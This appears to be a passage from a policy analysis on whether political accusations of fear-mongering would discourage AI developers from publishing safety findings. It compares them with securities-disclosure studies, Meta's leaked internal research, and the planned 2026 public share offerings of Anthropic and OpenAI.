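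A listed company that warns investors promptly and accurately has a good defence against the charge that it misled them, but accuracy does not protect an AI developer from an accusation of fear-mongering if the official objects to the warning's tone or to the policies that might follow from it. The securities studies are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much such an accusation would reduce disclosure. They do make it plausible that managers respond to penalties by publishing less of what is punished and more of what protects them.

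Meta's internal findings are closer in kind to those of AI developers, but they became public through a leak and court proceedings, while Anthropic and OpenAI published most of theirs by choice. An AI developer that copied Meta's alleged methods would restrict testing before it produced anything to publish. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would also expose them to securities suits. Investors could then sue a developer for omitting a serious finding that officials might attack it for disclosing.
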